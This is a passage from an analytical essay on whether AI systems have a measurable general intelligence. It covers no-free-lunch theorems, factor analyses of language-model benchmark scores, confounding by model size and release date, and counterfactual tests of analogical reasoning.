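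Machines may also combine or divide abilities in ways that people do not. People read with their eyes or fingers, but a language model receives text directly, so it can read very well without being able to see. Factor analyses of language models have not found the categories used to describe human abilities. The four narrower abilities that Ilić and Gignac expected did not fit their data, and the text-prediction factor from the 2023 analysis of 29 models has no obvious counterpart in the model of human abilities. These studies used too few kinds of test to rule out the human categories, but they give no reason to assume that they fit.

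The zero for memory storage depends on a related assumption about which abilities count as the machine's own. Hendrycks and colleagues describe long context windows (the amount of text that a model can take in at once) and internet search as "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to hide a weakness. They argue that these substitutes are inefficient and break down when a task requires weeks of accumulated experience. *A bad definition of AGI* objects that written reasoning steps are a workaround too, yet the testers allowed GPT-5 to use them. It is hard to find a principle that permits written reasoning and forbids written notes. The practical argument that notes fail over several weeks is better, but if they do, a test of that length would reveal it without the testers having to ban them.

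Hendrycks and colleagues have a reply to the main objection. They aim to define human-level AI, and checking whether a machine can do what an educated person can requires a list of what educated people can do, even if that list does not match the machine's inner workings. They do not assume that correlations between abilities in humans also hold in machines, and they concede that their list is incomplete and that other weights would be reasonable. Burnell and colleagues go further and think that some aspects of human cognition will probably prove irrelevant to machines, and that machines will probably develop abilities that fit none of the ten faculties.

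This reply works for a checklist if the tests measure the same abilities in machines as in people. But both groups also want to use profiles to diagnose weaknesses and predict where a system will fail. A low score for planning is useful as a diagnosis only if machines that score low on one planning test also tend to fail at others, and researchers can establish that only by testing machines.

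## The view that there is no single quantity to measure

The four views so far disagree about how to measure general ability, but they all assume that a system can have more or less of it. Sceptics doubt this for three independent reasons. Some argue that no system is general. Others point out that the evidence for g concerns differences between people, not the power to solve problems. Still others think that researchers do not need the concept of intelligence to compare AI systems.

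### Every possible problem

The mathematical case against general systems rests on the no-free-lunch theorem. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, considered programs that look for a good solution by trying one option after another. A problem $f$ gives each option a value, and there are finitely many options and values. For any two search methods $a_1$ and $a_2$, they proved that

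$$\sum_f P(d_m \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d_m \mid f, m, a_2)$$

where $d_m$ is the series of values that a method has found after $m$ different tries, and the sum covers every possible problem. Whatever series of values we count as a success, both methods produce it equally often. If a method beats random search on some problems, it must therefore lose to random search on the others, and by the same total amount.

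To see why, suppose there are two inputs, 1 and 2, and each gives an output of 0 or 1, so only four functions are possible. A search method tries one input first, looking for an output of 1. A learner sees the output for input 1 and has to predict the output for input 2.

| Output for 1 | Output for 2 | Search: try 1 first | Search: try 2 first | Learner: predict "same" | Learner: predict "different" |
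|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | fails | fails | right | wrong |
| 0 | 1 | fails | succeeds | wrong | right |
| 1 | 0 | succeeds | fails | wrong | right |
| 1 | 1 | succeeds | succeeds | right | wrong |

Every method gets two out of four right, even a learner that ignores what it saw and always predicts 1. The result is the same with more inputs. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) explains that, if all situations are equally likely, every method of making such yes-or-no predictions is wrong half the time on average.

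Experience doesn't help either. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) imagine an infinite population of creatures, each born with a rule that gives one of 19 answers to each of 19 possible inputs. Each day brings one input, and only the creatures whose answer matches the input survive. After the inputs 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors have a perfect record. But if the population began with every possible rule in equal numbers, only one survivor in 19 will get through a fourth day with a new input, the same proportion as on the first day.

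Researchers often take the precaution of testing methods on data they held back and choosing the one that does best. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, points out that always choosing the one that does worst would work equally well on average over all possible problems, so that average gives no justification for even this ordinary precaution.

### The problems that the world contains

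That last result suggests a flaw in using the theorem to argue against general intelligence. Nobody would choose the worst method, because nobody expects to face a random sample of all possible problems.

Almost all of those problems are noise. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, support this with a standard result about how few strings a program can compress. For example, fewer than one in 500,000 strings of 1,000 bits can be shortened by 20 bits or more. Real data are far more compressible, and quite different kinds of data share some structure. Goldblum and colleagues rearranged tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into images and gave them to neural networks designed for computer vision. The networks still detected real patterns, although the tables had no spatial structure.

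Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* gives the exact condition under which all search methods perform equally well on average over a set of equally likely problems. Shuffling the values of any problem among its options must produce a problem that is also in the set. Real problems are unlikely to meet this condition. Shuffling the heights on a map of the Alps, for example, would put peaks and valley floors side by side at random, unlike any real landscape. Pfister and Jud's *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that intelligence is useful only in a world with some regularities, since a completely random world would offer nothing to learn.

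Wolpert and Macready warned that the existence of structure in problems does not by itself justify any particular method, because the method has to match the structure. They did not claim that all problems are equally likely in practice. Their warning is correct, and it means that any general learner depends on a lucky or well-chosen bias. Legg and Hutter's bias was to give simple environments more weight. But Wolpert and Macready's theorem only rules out a system that beats chance across all conceivable problems, and leaves open how many real-world problems one system could handle.

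### LeCun and Hassabis on human generality

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who long led AI research at Meta, thinks human intelligence is highly specialised. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that he made this argument on a podcast, where he also said that "general intelligence" is a name for human-level intelligence. His example was chess, which people play badly because they cannot remember enough positions to search far ahead.

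*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) develops this argument. It argues that Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player ever, is only good compared with other people, and that it is not hard to write a program that beats him. People find walking easy and chess hard because walking mattered more for survival. On this account, they feel general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. In a talk reported by Columbia Engineering, LeCun said that the problems we can imagine are just the ones we are able to imagine.

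Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied in December 2025 that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from. But he argued that a general system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, much like a Turing machine, the mathematical model of a computer that can run any program. Hassabis considers both brains and large AI models to be approximate Turing machines. He also found it amazing that people with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all, as well as science and the 747.

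The Turing-machine argument implies that even a cheap laptop is as general as a person, because the laptop can also run any program given enough time and memory. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have finite memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems, which is surely true.

Hassabis's argument is stronger when he cites chess and the 747. Designing aircraft played no part in our ancestors' survival, so human learning extends far beyond the tasks that shaped it. LeCun's example shows only that people are far from the best possible chess players. A system can be broad without being the best at anything, just as a decathlete can be an excellent all-round athlete while losing to a specialist in every event.

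The sceptics have a better argument, which is that improving one ability can weaken another. Goldfeder and colleagues note that training one model on several tasks can make it worse at some of them, because the tasks compete for the model's limited capacity. They expect a system that both folds laundry and predicts how proteins fold to do worse on proteins than a specialist system. Alison Gopnik gave Scientific American a human example. Young children learn quickly and flexibly, but their rapidly changing minds make them poor long-term planners.

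If such trade-offs were the main difference between AI models, many benchmark scores would correlate negatively, but the published studies mostly found positive correlations. This doesn't rule out trade-offs, because a large model may beat a small one at two tasks even though each task takes capacity away from the other in both models.

Goldfeder and colleagues still want to measure how quickly a system learns new tasks, much as Chollet does, but they would drop the human reference point and include any task with "utility", which they deliberately leave undefined. They therefore keep a single quantity but leave others to decide which tasks it covers.

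### A population without g

The second argument accepts that Spearman's correlations are real but denies that they describe a capacity to solve problems. The correlation between scores $X$ and $Y$ on two tests is

$$r = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(X, Y)}{\sigma_X \, \sigma_Y}$$

The numerator is the covariance, which measures how much the two scores rise and fall together from person to person. The denominator is the product of their standard deviations, which measure how much people's scores differ on each test.

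If a thousand copies of one brilliant mind all got full marks on every test, their scores would not vary, so the correlation formula would give 0/0, leaving no correlation to analyse. The population would be extremely able but have no g. If the copies made occasional random slips, their scores would differ a little, but a slip on one test would not predict slips on another, so the tests would look unrelated.

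The level of ability can also change without affecting g. If everybody gained 20 points on every test, all the correlations would stay the same. A population with low ability and one with high ability can therefore have an equally strong general factor.

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller separates two meanings of "intelligence", a universal cognitive ability that people share and g, which concerns how they differ. He thinks people go wrong when they conflate the two, for example by imagining a superintelligence as a person with an IQ of 900. IQ is usually scaled to an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. An IQ of 900 would be about 53 standard deviations above average, which on a normal curve means about one person in $10^{620}$. Such a score would be a rank in a population that could never exist, not a measure of what the machine could do.

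A capacity, by contrast, can be identified without comparing individuals. A bacterium that swims for longer when the sugar around it increases is good at finding food, even if every other bacterium is equally good at it. Krakauer also stresses that "general intelligence" in psychology refers to correlations between abilities, not the number of abilities, which is one reason he looks at the number of dimensions in AI models' scores.

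The same problem affects the common factor in AI. When analysts report that one factor accounts for 75 per cent of the variance, they describe differences within a particular sample of models. If every developer caught up with the leader, the factor could disappear from a sample of new models even though AI was more capable than ever.

The argument is weaker against the Epoch Capabilities Index, where a model that solves harder tasks gets a higher score even if other models improve just as much. But analysts still need models that differ from one another to check whether a single dimension is enough. Neither the index nor the variance figure shows that a system could solve every problem.

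### Comparing systems without the word

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, think that evaluators should simply stop trying to measure intelligence. They identify three assumptions behind such attempts:

- **Generality:** a good system performs well across many tasks.
- **Stability:** some fixed set of tasks can represent ability.
- **Realism:** a real inner property, intelligence, produces the performance.

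They express each assumption as a way to score a model $M$, whose performance on task $t$ is $f_M(t)$:

$$E_G = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}\,[f_M(t)] \qquad E_S = F\big(f_M(t) : t \in S\big) \qquad E_R = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}\,[g_t(I(M))]$$

$E_G$ is the average performance over tasks drawn from a distribution $Q$, which determines how often each task comes up. $E_S$ combines the scores on a fixed set $S$ using some rule $F$. In $E_R$, performance on each task is a function $g_t$ of the model's intelligence $I(M)$, and that function depends on the task.

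Dhar and colleagues give the example of three engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. One trains a robot on all three sports and succeeds. Another assumes that only handball and badminton matter, so the robot fails at polo. The third tries to give a robot "athletic intelligence" and fails because the three sports make incompatible demands.

The case against stability is convincing because developers regularly exhaust benchmarks and people keep finding new uses for AI. The case against realism is weaker. Dhar and colleagues stipulate that the last engineer fails, but their successful robot learns "a representation that transfers flexibly across all tasks", which seems close to athletic intelligence. The formulas don't distinguish the two positions either. If intelligence produces performance, then $g_t(I(M))$ equals $f_M(t)$, so $E_R$ and $E_G$ are equal.

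Dhar and colleagues show that one can calculate an average score without believing that it reflects an inner property. They also argue that scores could correlate because tasks have overlapping demands, so intelligence isn't needed to explain the correlation. This is a fair point about scoring, but developers who want to predict the effects of training still need to know why the scores correlate.

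Dhar and colleagues also want to capture reliability, because two systems can have the same average when one fails at trivial tasks and the other only at the hardest. They plot success $\psi(h)$ against task difficulty $h$, calculate the spread $S_M$ of the successes, and define generality as its reciprocal:

$$S_M^2 = \int_0^\infty (h - \bar{h})^2 \, \psi(h)\, dh \qquad \Gamma_M = \frac{1}{S_M}$$

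Here $\bar{h}$ is the average difficulty of the successes. The idea is that a general system succeeds at everything up to some level and then declines, instead of succeeding here and there. Three made-up systems, which always succeed within the ranges given and always fail outside them, expose a problem:

| System | Difficulty of the tasks it can do | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0 to 1 | 0.29 | 3.46 |
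| Patchy | 0 to 0.5 and 1.5 to 2 | 0.76 | 1.31 |
| Strong | 0 to 2 | 0.82 | 1.22 |

The strong system can do everything the other two can, but it gets the lowest score because its successes cover a wider range of difficulty. The measure only makes sense alongside a second number for the difficulty of the tasks a system can do, so breadth and reliability are not a single quantity either.

### Choosing the tasks again

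The averages in this proposal also depend on $Q$, which somebody has to choose. Suppose one robot scores 0.9 at handball, 0.8 at badminton and 0.1 at polo, while another scores 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7. With equal weights, the first robot has the higher average, 0.60 to 0.57. If polo counts for half and the other sports for a quarter each, the second robot has the higher average, 0.60 to 0.48. Dhar and colleagues ask only for a "diverse and representative sample of tasks", which leaves open what the sample should represent.

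Raji, Bender and colleagues had criticised benchmarks on similar grounds in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021). The title comes from a children's book in which Grover, the *Sesame Street* character, visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. They argued that benchmarks such as ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of language tasks, are like that museum. Each is a limited collection that particular people put together, but researchers took high scores as progress towards general ability. Adding more tasks would not solve this, because people would still be deciding which ones to include.

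*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) formalises the claim that no notion of generality is independent of a distribution of tasks. It also proves that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can stop a system from qualifying as AGI. This is a problem for pass-or-fail verdicts, but average scores are less sensitive to such changes. If scores run from 0 to 1, moving 1 per cent of the weight to other tasks changes the average by at most 0.01.

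So breadth brings back the problem of choosing and weighting tasks, but the problem is easier to handle when a measure has a stated purpose. A hospital can weight tasks by how often its staff do them, and a law firm can use different weights. They will get different numbers for the same model, and neither will be its general ability. But as long as scores on different tasks correlate strongly, both sets of weights will rank most models in much the same order.

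## Is the common factor an ability, or a trace of model size and training?

Scores on different tasks can correlate even if no general ability causes them to. In *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, Thomson (1916) used dice to produce nearly the same regular pattern of correlations that Spearman had taken as proof of a general ability.

### Correlations from dice

Suppose somebody throws a set of dice, writes down the total, leaves half of the dice lying and throws the other half again. The two totals have half their dice in common, and over many repetitions they correlate at 0.5. More generally, if one total uses $a$ dice, another uses $b$, and they share $c$ of them, the correlation is

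$$r = \frac{c}{\sqrt{ab}}$$

Thomson used dice to imitate ten mental tests. The score on each test was the total of its own set of dice, and some dice counted towards several tests. For example, one test used 20 dice and another 21, with 5 in common, which gives a correlation of 0.24. No die counted towards more than five of the ten tests, so the set-up included nothing like a general ability. Thomson and his students threw 145 dice for each of 36 imaginary schoolboys. They then applied Spearman's own criterion, which should be about 1 if there is a general factor, and got 1.04.

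Thomson admitted that he had arranged the overlaps deliberately. He argued that Spearman's criterion would wrongly accept this arrangement and many others. He said that the mathematics left entirely open whether general ability exists.

In his later theory, chance decides which elements each test uses. Imagine that the mind contains $N$ independent elements, such as facts, habits and tricks, and that each test draws on a random half of them. Any two tests then share about a quarter of all the elements, so

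$$r = \frac{N/4}{\sqrt{N/2 \times N/2}} = 0.5$$

Four such tests would all correlate with one another at 0.5, like the four in the earlier worked example, so factor analysis would yield the same general factor.

If the tests use fractions $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the elements instead of half each, the expected correlation is $\sqrt{p_1} \times \sqrt{p_2}$, a product of one number for each test. A single shared ability gives the same product rule, so Spearman's proportional columns fit both theories equally well.

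Tredoux objects that if an element can help with any test, it is already a piece of general ability. This is partly right. In the example, each test correlates at about 0.71 with the total of all the elements, and factor analysis gives the same correlation between each test and the general factor. The factor would therefore measure something real, a person's total across all the elements. But the theories still differ on the effects of improvement, because improving one element helps with only about half of the tests, while improving a single shared ability would help with all of them.

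*The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) points out that correlations can't distinguish the two theories, and suggests looking at the shape of the data. If one ability lay behind every test, people's scores would lie along a straight line, apart from noise, while Thomson's elements would scatter them in all directions. This might be easier to check with AI systems, because testers can repeat a test many times to average out the noise. But a stable skill that helps with only one test would also scatter the scores.

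Positive correlations can also arise in other ways. In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues proposed mutualism, in which mental processes help one another develop. For example, a child who reads well learns more words, and a larger vocabulary makes reading easier, so the two abilities can become correlated even if they were unrelated at the start. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* describes process overlap theory, Kovacs and Conway's newer version of Thomson's idea. In this theory, tests draw on some processes that serve many kinds of task, such as those that control attention, and on others that serve only one kind.

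### A population that developers design

Krakauer notes that AI models are not a random sample from a natural population, because developers build each model to improve on earlier ones. Developers also train their models on much of the same internet text and try to do well on the same known benchmarks. Any of these factors could make scores rise together without a shared ability.

The table shows made-up scores for 12 models. In each cell, the first number is for translation and the second for arithmetic.

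| Year | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 20, 20 | 20, 40 | 40, 20 | 40, 40 |
| 2024 | 40, 40 | 40, 60 | 60, 40 | 60, 60 |
| 2025 | 60, 60 | 60, 80 | 80, 60 | 80, 80 |

Within any one year, the correlation between the models' translation and arithmetic scores is 0. But both scores rise by 20 points a year, so across all 12 models the correlation is 0.73, which happens to equal the average correlation that Ilić and Gignac found between their tests. The result would be the same if the three rows were small, medium and large models instead of three years.

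Subtracting each year's average brings the correlation back to 0, but on real data this correction may remove too much. If models got better at both skills because developers had improved one general ability, the correction would remove that improvement too. Zhu (2026) similarly argues in *One Capability or Many* that later models benefit from newer data, algorithms and training, so the part of their scores that follows release date includes real progress. A correlation that survives the correction therefore needs some explanation besides release date, while one that disappears could have come from release date alone or from improvement in a general ability.

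### A factor that may be weakening

Krakauer collected results for 39 models, released between February 2019 and December 2025, on 14 benchmarks. He had scores for only 42 per cent of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. His main analysis uses the 19 models with results on all five of MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). One component accounted for 90 per cent of the variance in these models' scores.

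Release date explained 47 to 72 per cent of the variance in scores, depending on the benchmark. After Krakauer subtracted this trend, the first component accounted for 77 per cent of the remaining variance, and all ten correlations were still positive, averaging 0.71. The trend therefore inflated the common factor in this sample but doesn't fully explain it.

Krakauer also split the models by period. This analysis leaves out GPQA Diamond, which gives him 22 models with complete results.

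| Period | Number of models | Share of variance on the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

He thinks the decline reflects growing specialisation. Until early 2024 the leading developers improved their models in much the same way, by making them larger and training them on more data, so the models got better at everything together. Then the developers began to specialise, building reasoning models, models tuned for programming, and models that rely on tools.

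This may well have happened, but four models are too few to show it. Even if the four benchmarks were unrelated, their first component would account for about 60 per cent of the variance on average in a sample of four models, because scores from so few models often correlate by chance. The average correlation among the newest models was 0.43. For a single pair of benchmarks and four models, a correlation of that size is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.9 to 0.98. Krakauer acknowledges that his significance test cannot be applied to this group, and that no second factor passed it in any other group.

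The comparison between the two middle periods is slightly better. With all five benchmarks included, the first component's share fell from 92 to 77 per cent, which means the average correlation fell from about 0.90 to 0.71. But each period has only seven models with complete results, and with so few models, a gap of this size in the correlation between a single pair of benchmarks could easily arise by chance.

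The decline may also have occurred because the best models were approaching the maximum score on some of these benchmarks. Krakauer himself warns that a benchmark becomes useless for factor analysis once scores get that high. If every model scores between 94 and 96 per cent, most of the differences are noise, which weakens the common factor even if the models' abilities are related in the same way as before.

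Krakauer also bases his case for specialisation on the scores left over after he subtracts the common factor. Seven of the ten correlations between these leftover scores were negative, with an average of −0.24, and he concludes that models gain some skills at the expense of others. I think this is mostly an artefact of the subtraction. All five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the factor, so each model's five leftover scores add up to roughly zero, and a model that is above zero on one benchmark has to be below zero on others. If the leftover scores vary by the same amount on every benchmark, their average correlation has to be −0.25, whether or not models trade one skill for another.

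The leftovers might still form a meaningful pattern, since competition mathematics went together with graduate-level science (0.59) and school arithmetic with programming (0.53). But the link between competition mathematics and science fell from 0.92 to 0.13 between the two middle periods, so it is hard to treat these pairs as stable groups of abilities.

Larger samples still show a single common factor. Haznitrama and colleagues found one in 156 models. Zhu also found one in the scores of 96 configurations of recent models on 12 benchmarks from July 2026. Each configuration is a model with a particular setting for how much it reasons. The first component accounted for 79 per cent of the variance in Zhu's data.

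Zhu then tried to remove the effect of release date. In an analysis with three factors, the largest factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent, but the uncertainty was large enough that the true fall could be zero. Counting each model only once made the fall 24.1 points instead of 14.9. For 58 configurations with known training computation, removing the effect of date lowered the share by 16.5 points, but removing the effects of both date and computation lowered it by only 9.3. Because the share fell less when more was removed, it is too unstable to show how much of the factor comes from time.

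Zhu recommends comparing models released at about the same time, which is sensible whatever the true figure is. Benchmark scores seem to contain information that release dates don't. *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026) reports that scores on other benchmarks correctly ordered 83 per cent of pairs of newly released systems, more than release date did.

### Separating size from ability

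Researchers usually measure a model's size by its number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a thesis by Ryan Kearns, argues that the common factor is largely a stand-in for model size. Kearns analysed the scores of 4,395 freely available models, ranging from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters, on 19 tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. The tasks include detecting sarcasm and working out what shape a piece of drawing code would produce.

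In an ordinary factor analysis with five factors, the largest accounted for 72 per cent of the variance that the tasks shared. Model size explained 47 per cent of the differences between models on this factor, although Kearns had not included size in the analysis. Larger models tend to do better on every task, so differences in size make scores on different tasks correlate, and factor analysis detects such correlations.

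Kearns also predicted each score from model size and kept only the difference between the actual and predicted scores. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so three quarters of it remained. Some of the remaining correlation may reflect how much training each model had, since developers can train models of the same size on very different amounts of text.

His main proposal, the structured capabilities model, builds size into the factor analysis. It has two equations:

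$$b_{ij} = \sum_k L_{ik} f_{kj} + e_{ij} \qquad\qquad f_{kj} = w_k \ln n_j + \varepsilon_{kj}$$

The first equation is an ordinary factor model. The score $b_{ij}$ of model $j$ on task $i$ is a weighted sum of the model's abilities $f_{kj}$, plus an error $e_{ij}$ specific to the task. The weight $L_{ik}$ measures how much task $i$ depends on ability $k$. In the second equation, each ability grows with the number of parameters $n_j$ at its own rate $w_k$. The term $\varepsilon_{kj}$ is the part of the ability that size doesn't explain.

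Suppose $w_k$ is 0.5 for some ability. A model with ten times as many parameters as another should then have about 1.15 more units of that ability ($0.5 \times \ln 10$). If a model with 7 billion parameters is as able as a typical one with 70 billion, its $\varepsilon$ is about 1.15.

Scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve as models get larger, so Kearns first put them on a different scale. If $c$ is the score that guessing would give, the new score is essentially

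$$\ln\frac{b - c}{1 - b}$$

which stretches out differences near the top and bottom of the range.

With these changes, no single factor dominated. The three largest accounted for 41, 36 and 14 per cent of the shared variance. Kearns associates the first with simple counting and parsing, the second with reasoning and a feel for meaning, and the third with keeping track of several steps. He concludes that including model size in the analysis shows the general factor to be illusory.

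But another of Kearns's results undermines this conclusion. He also fitted a version with the rescaled scores but without size, and its three largest factors accounted for 41, 37 and 14 per cent. Rescaling the scores had therefore already broken up the dominant factor, and adding size made almost no difference.

The three factors are not independent either. Model size explains 38, 55 and 42 per cent of the differences between models on these factors, so size alone would make the first two correlate at about $\sqrt{0.38 \times 0.55}$, or 0.46. Correlated factors can have a more general factor above them, as in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, but here that factor might again be size.

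Measures of fit conflict on whether to include size. AIC and BIC, which weigh how well a model explains the data against its complexity, are better with size included. On the rescaled scores, the AIC is 218,743 with size and 222,038 without, and lower is better. This mainly confirms that size helps to predict scores, which was not in doubt. Measures of absolute fit are better with size left out. The comparative fit index, where 1 is perfect, is 0.978 with size and 0.984 without, and both count as excellent.

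Kearns then tested how well the estimated abilities predict scores on a new task. He left out each of the 19 tasks in turn and estimated the models' abilities from the other 18. He fitted the relationship between those abilities and the lowest 80 per cent of scores on the omitted task, then used it to predict the top 20 per cent. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for a method based on principal components, and 3.56 for model size alone.

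The structured model did better than principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference in average error was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70 per cent of it came from a single task, temporal sequences. The large error for size alone is more informative. Kearns gave the principal components no direct information about size, yet they predicted far better than size did, which would not have happened if they reflected only how large each model was.

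Models of the same size can also differ greatly in ability. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the score that only the top 2 per cent of models of a given size exceed. For models with 13 billion parameters, this score on the hardest problems in MATH rose from 3 per cent to 94 per cent between the earliest and latest dates in the data. Size can't explain this rise, so better training presumably does. But larger models still had an advantage at the end of the period, both on the MATH problems and on MMLU-Pro, a test that depends more on knowledge.

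Kearns's analysis would be difficult to extend to the leading models because most of their developers don't publish parameter counts. His data come from a leaderboard that closed in March 2025. Its creators considered it obsolete because it did not test the newer models' reasoning and agentic abilities.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Several explanations predict the same correlations between finished models. Their predictions differ more when researchers hold the models' backgrounds constant or change one thing about how the models are trained.

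| Explanation | Scores of models with the same size, date and training data | Effect of extra training on one skill |
|---|---|---|
| One shared ability | Still correlate, if the models differ in that ability | Other skills improve too, if the training raises the shared ability |
| Overlapping elements | Still correlate | Only tests that use the improved elements benefit |
| Mutual help between skills | Still correlate | Other skills improve later, as the model goes on learning |
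| Size | No longer correlate | Other skills stay the same |
| Developers training for every test | No longer correlate | Other skills stay the same |

The evidence on the middle column is incomplete. Most of the correlation remained when Kearns controlled for model size and when Krakauer removed the time trend, so size and date probably explain a substantial part of the common factor, but not most of it. But none of these studies controlled for what was in the training data, so training on many subjects at once could still account for much of what remains.

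A developer could test this by training a few dozen small models of the same size on the same amount of text, with a different mix of subjects for each. If models given extra programming text in place of cookery and sports did better on logic puzzles, medical diagnosis and the interpretation of poems, that would favour a shared ability. If they improved only on the logic puzzles, overlapping elements would be the better explanation. If the extra text helped only with programming, the correlations among commercial models would probably owe more to developers trying to improve many skills at once.

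Researchers would need to test the same models repeatedly during training to find out whether skills help one another. If so, models that are ahead in reading early on should later improve faster in mathematics than models that were equally good at mathematics but worse at reading. Developers can run this test more easily than outsiders because they can save copies of a model as it learns and they know what data it was trained on.

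## Do correct answers on reasoning tests show abstract reasoning in machines?

A person who completes an unfamiliar pattern has probably noticed the rule behind it, because people have few other ways of getting it right. A language model has more, such as drawing on millions of similar puzzles or exploiting a quirk in how the tester typed the question. Psychologists validated their reasoning tests on people, so they never had to rule out these methods. If models use them, a high score may not show the ability it shows in a person.

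### What an IQ of 130 means for a chatbot

To give a chatbot an IQ, a tester gives it a human IQ test, counts the right answers, and uses a table to find the IQ of a person with the same count. An IQ of 130 is two standard deviations above average, so about one person in 44 scores higher. A person's IQ also helps predict other things, such as how well they will do on other mental tests. Both the table and the predictions are based entirely on data from people.

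Using them for a model requires measurement invariance, which can be written as

$$P(X \mid \theta, \text{person}) = P(X \mid \theta, \text{model})$$

where $\theta$ is the ability and $X$ is the test score. A person and a model with the same ability must have the same chance of getting any particular score.

Suppose a test has 40 puzzles, and 30 right answers correspond to an IQ of 130 and 20 to an IQ of 105. For one model, 20 of the puzzles are of a type that was common in its training data. It solves all of those and half of the others, so it gets 30 right and scores 130. A person who finds all 40 unfamiliar and also solves half gets 20 right and scores 105. The model and the person are equally good at unfamiliar puzzles, but their scores differ by 25 points.

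Gignac and Szodorai require the same test procedure for everyone, and ideally they would keep test-takers from knowing what type of question to expect. Both conditions are hard to meet with a chatbot. Raven's matrices, for instance, are pictures, so a tester has to turn them into words or symbols for a model that reads only text.

The choice of format can also make models look stronger or weaker relative to people. Haznitrama and colleagues made a text version of Raven's matrices with strings of characters in place of shapes. When test-takers had to write the missing string, GPT-5 solved 60.5 per cent of the puzzles and nine people averaged 44 per cent. On image puzzles, the models generally did worse than on text, while people in an earlier study had averaged 81 per cent. The text puzzles were not translations of the image puzzles and may have been harder, which could explain why people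 scored lower on them but not why the models did better.

### The dispute over analogies

In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, matched or beat university students on several kinds of analogy problem. One kind uses strings of letters. If a b c d becomes a b c e, most people say that i j k l should become i j k m. Another kind uses grids of digits modelled on Raven's matrices. If the rows are 4 7 1, 7 1 4 and 1 4 ?, the missing digit is 7, because every row contains the same three digits. Webb, Holyoak and Lu concluded that GPT-3 had developed a general ability to reason by analogy.

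However, letter-string problems go back to the 1980s and use the ordinary English alphabet, so GPT-3 may have seen similar material in training. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, therefore tested it with an invented alphabet that was unlikely to appear in its training data, and it did worse than with the usual one.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a larger version of this test with three OpenAI models and more than 250 people. They moved between 2 and 20 letters of the alphabet to new positions, or replaced the letters with symbols in a fixed order. If e and m swap places, for example, m follows d and e follows l. So if a b c d becomes a b c m, i j k l should become i j k e. On the simplest problems, people did about equally well with every alphabet and averaged 75 per cent. The models did worse as the alphabet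 became less familiar, and averaged between 35 and 49 per cent. This contrast largely disappeared on the hardest problems, which combined several changes at once. People averaged 26 per cent on these, and the best model averaged 20 per cent.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the models had trouble with counting, not with analogies. Solving these problems requires working out each letter's position in the new alphabet, and language models were known to count badly. When they let GPT-4 write and run code, it used the code to look up the letters' positions and did about as well as people on these problems.

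This is decent evidence that counting was part of the problem, but the two versions differed in more than access to code. Webb and colleagues told the version without code to give only the answer, while the version with code could reason at length first, which may have helped too. Lewis and Mitchell had also found that their models could generally name the letter before or after a given one in the new alphabets. Still, a model that can do each step separately may fail when it has to combine them.

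Counting is a less convincing explanation for what happened with the digit grids. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| | Original grids | Blank in a random position | Symbols instead of digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72 | 77 | 70 |
| GPT-3.5 | 81 | 48 | 79 |
| GPT-4 | 81 | 48 | 79 |

Both models beat people on the original grids, where the blank is always in the bottom right corner. When Lewis and Mitchell put the blank in a random position, both scored far below people. GPT-4 could locate the blank in all nine positions, so it could parse the format. The original grids may have been easier for the models because the answer came at the end, where it continued the text. If so, the random position could be another side difficulty, like counting, but part of the original success also depended on the layout.

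Neither side tested models trained to reason in steps. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar check on a later model, GPT-5.2. Models usually receive ARC-AGI puzzles as grids of digits, each standing for a colour. The check replaced the digits with symbols such as ! and &, which leaves the puzzles unchanged. In two runs on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, the score fell from 77 and 81 per cent to 63 and 67 per cent. On ARC-AGI-2, it fell from about 23 per cent in both runs to 17 and 13 per cent.

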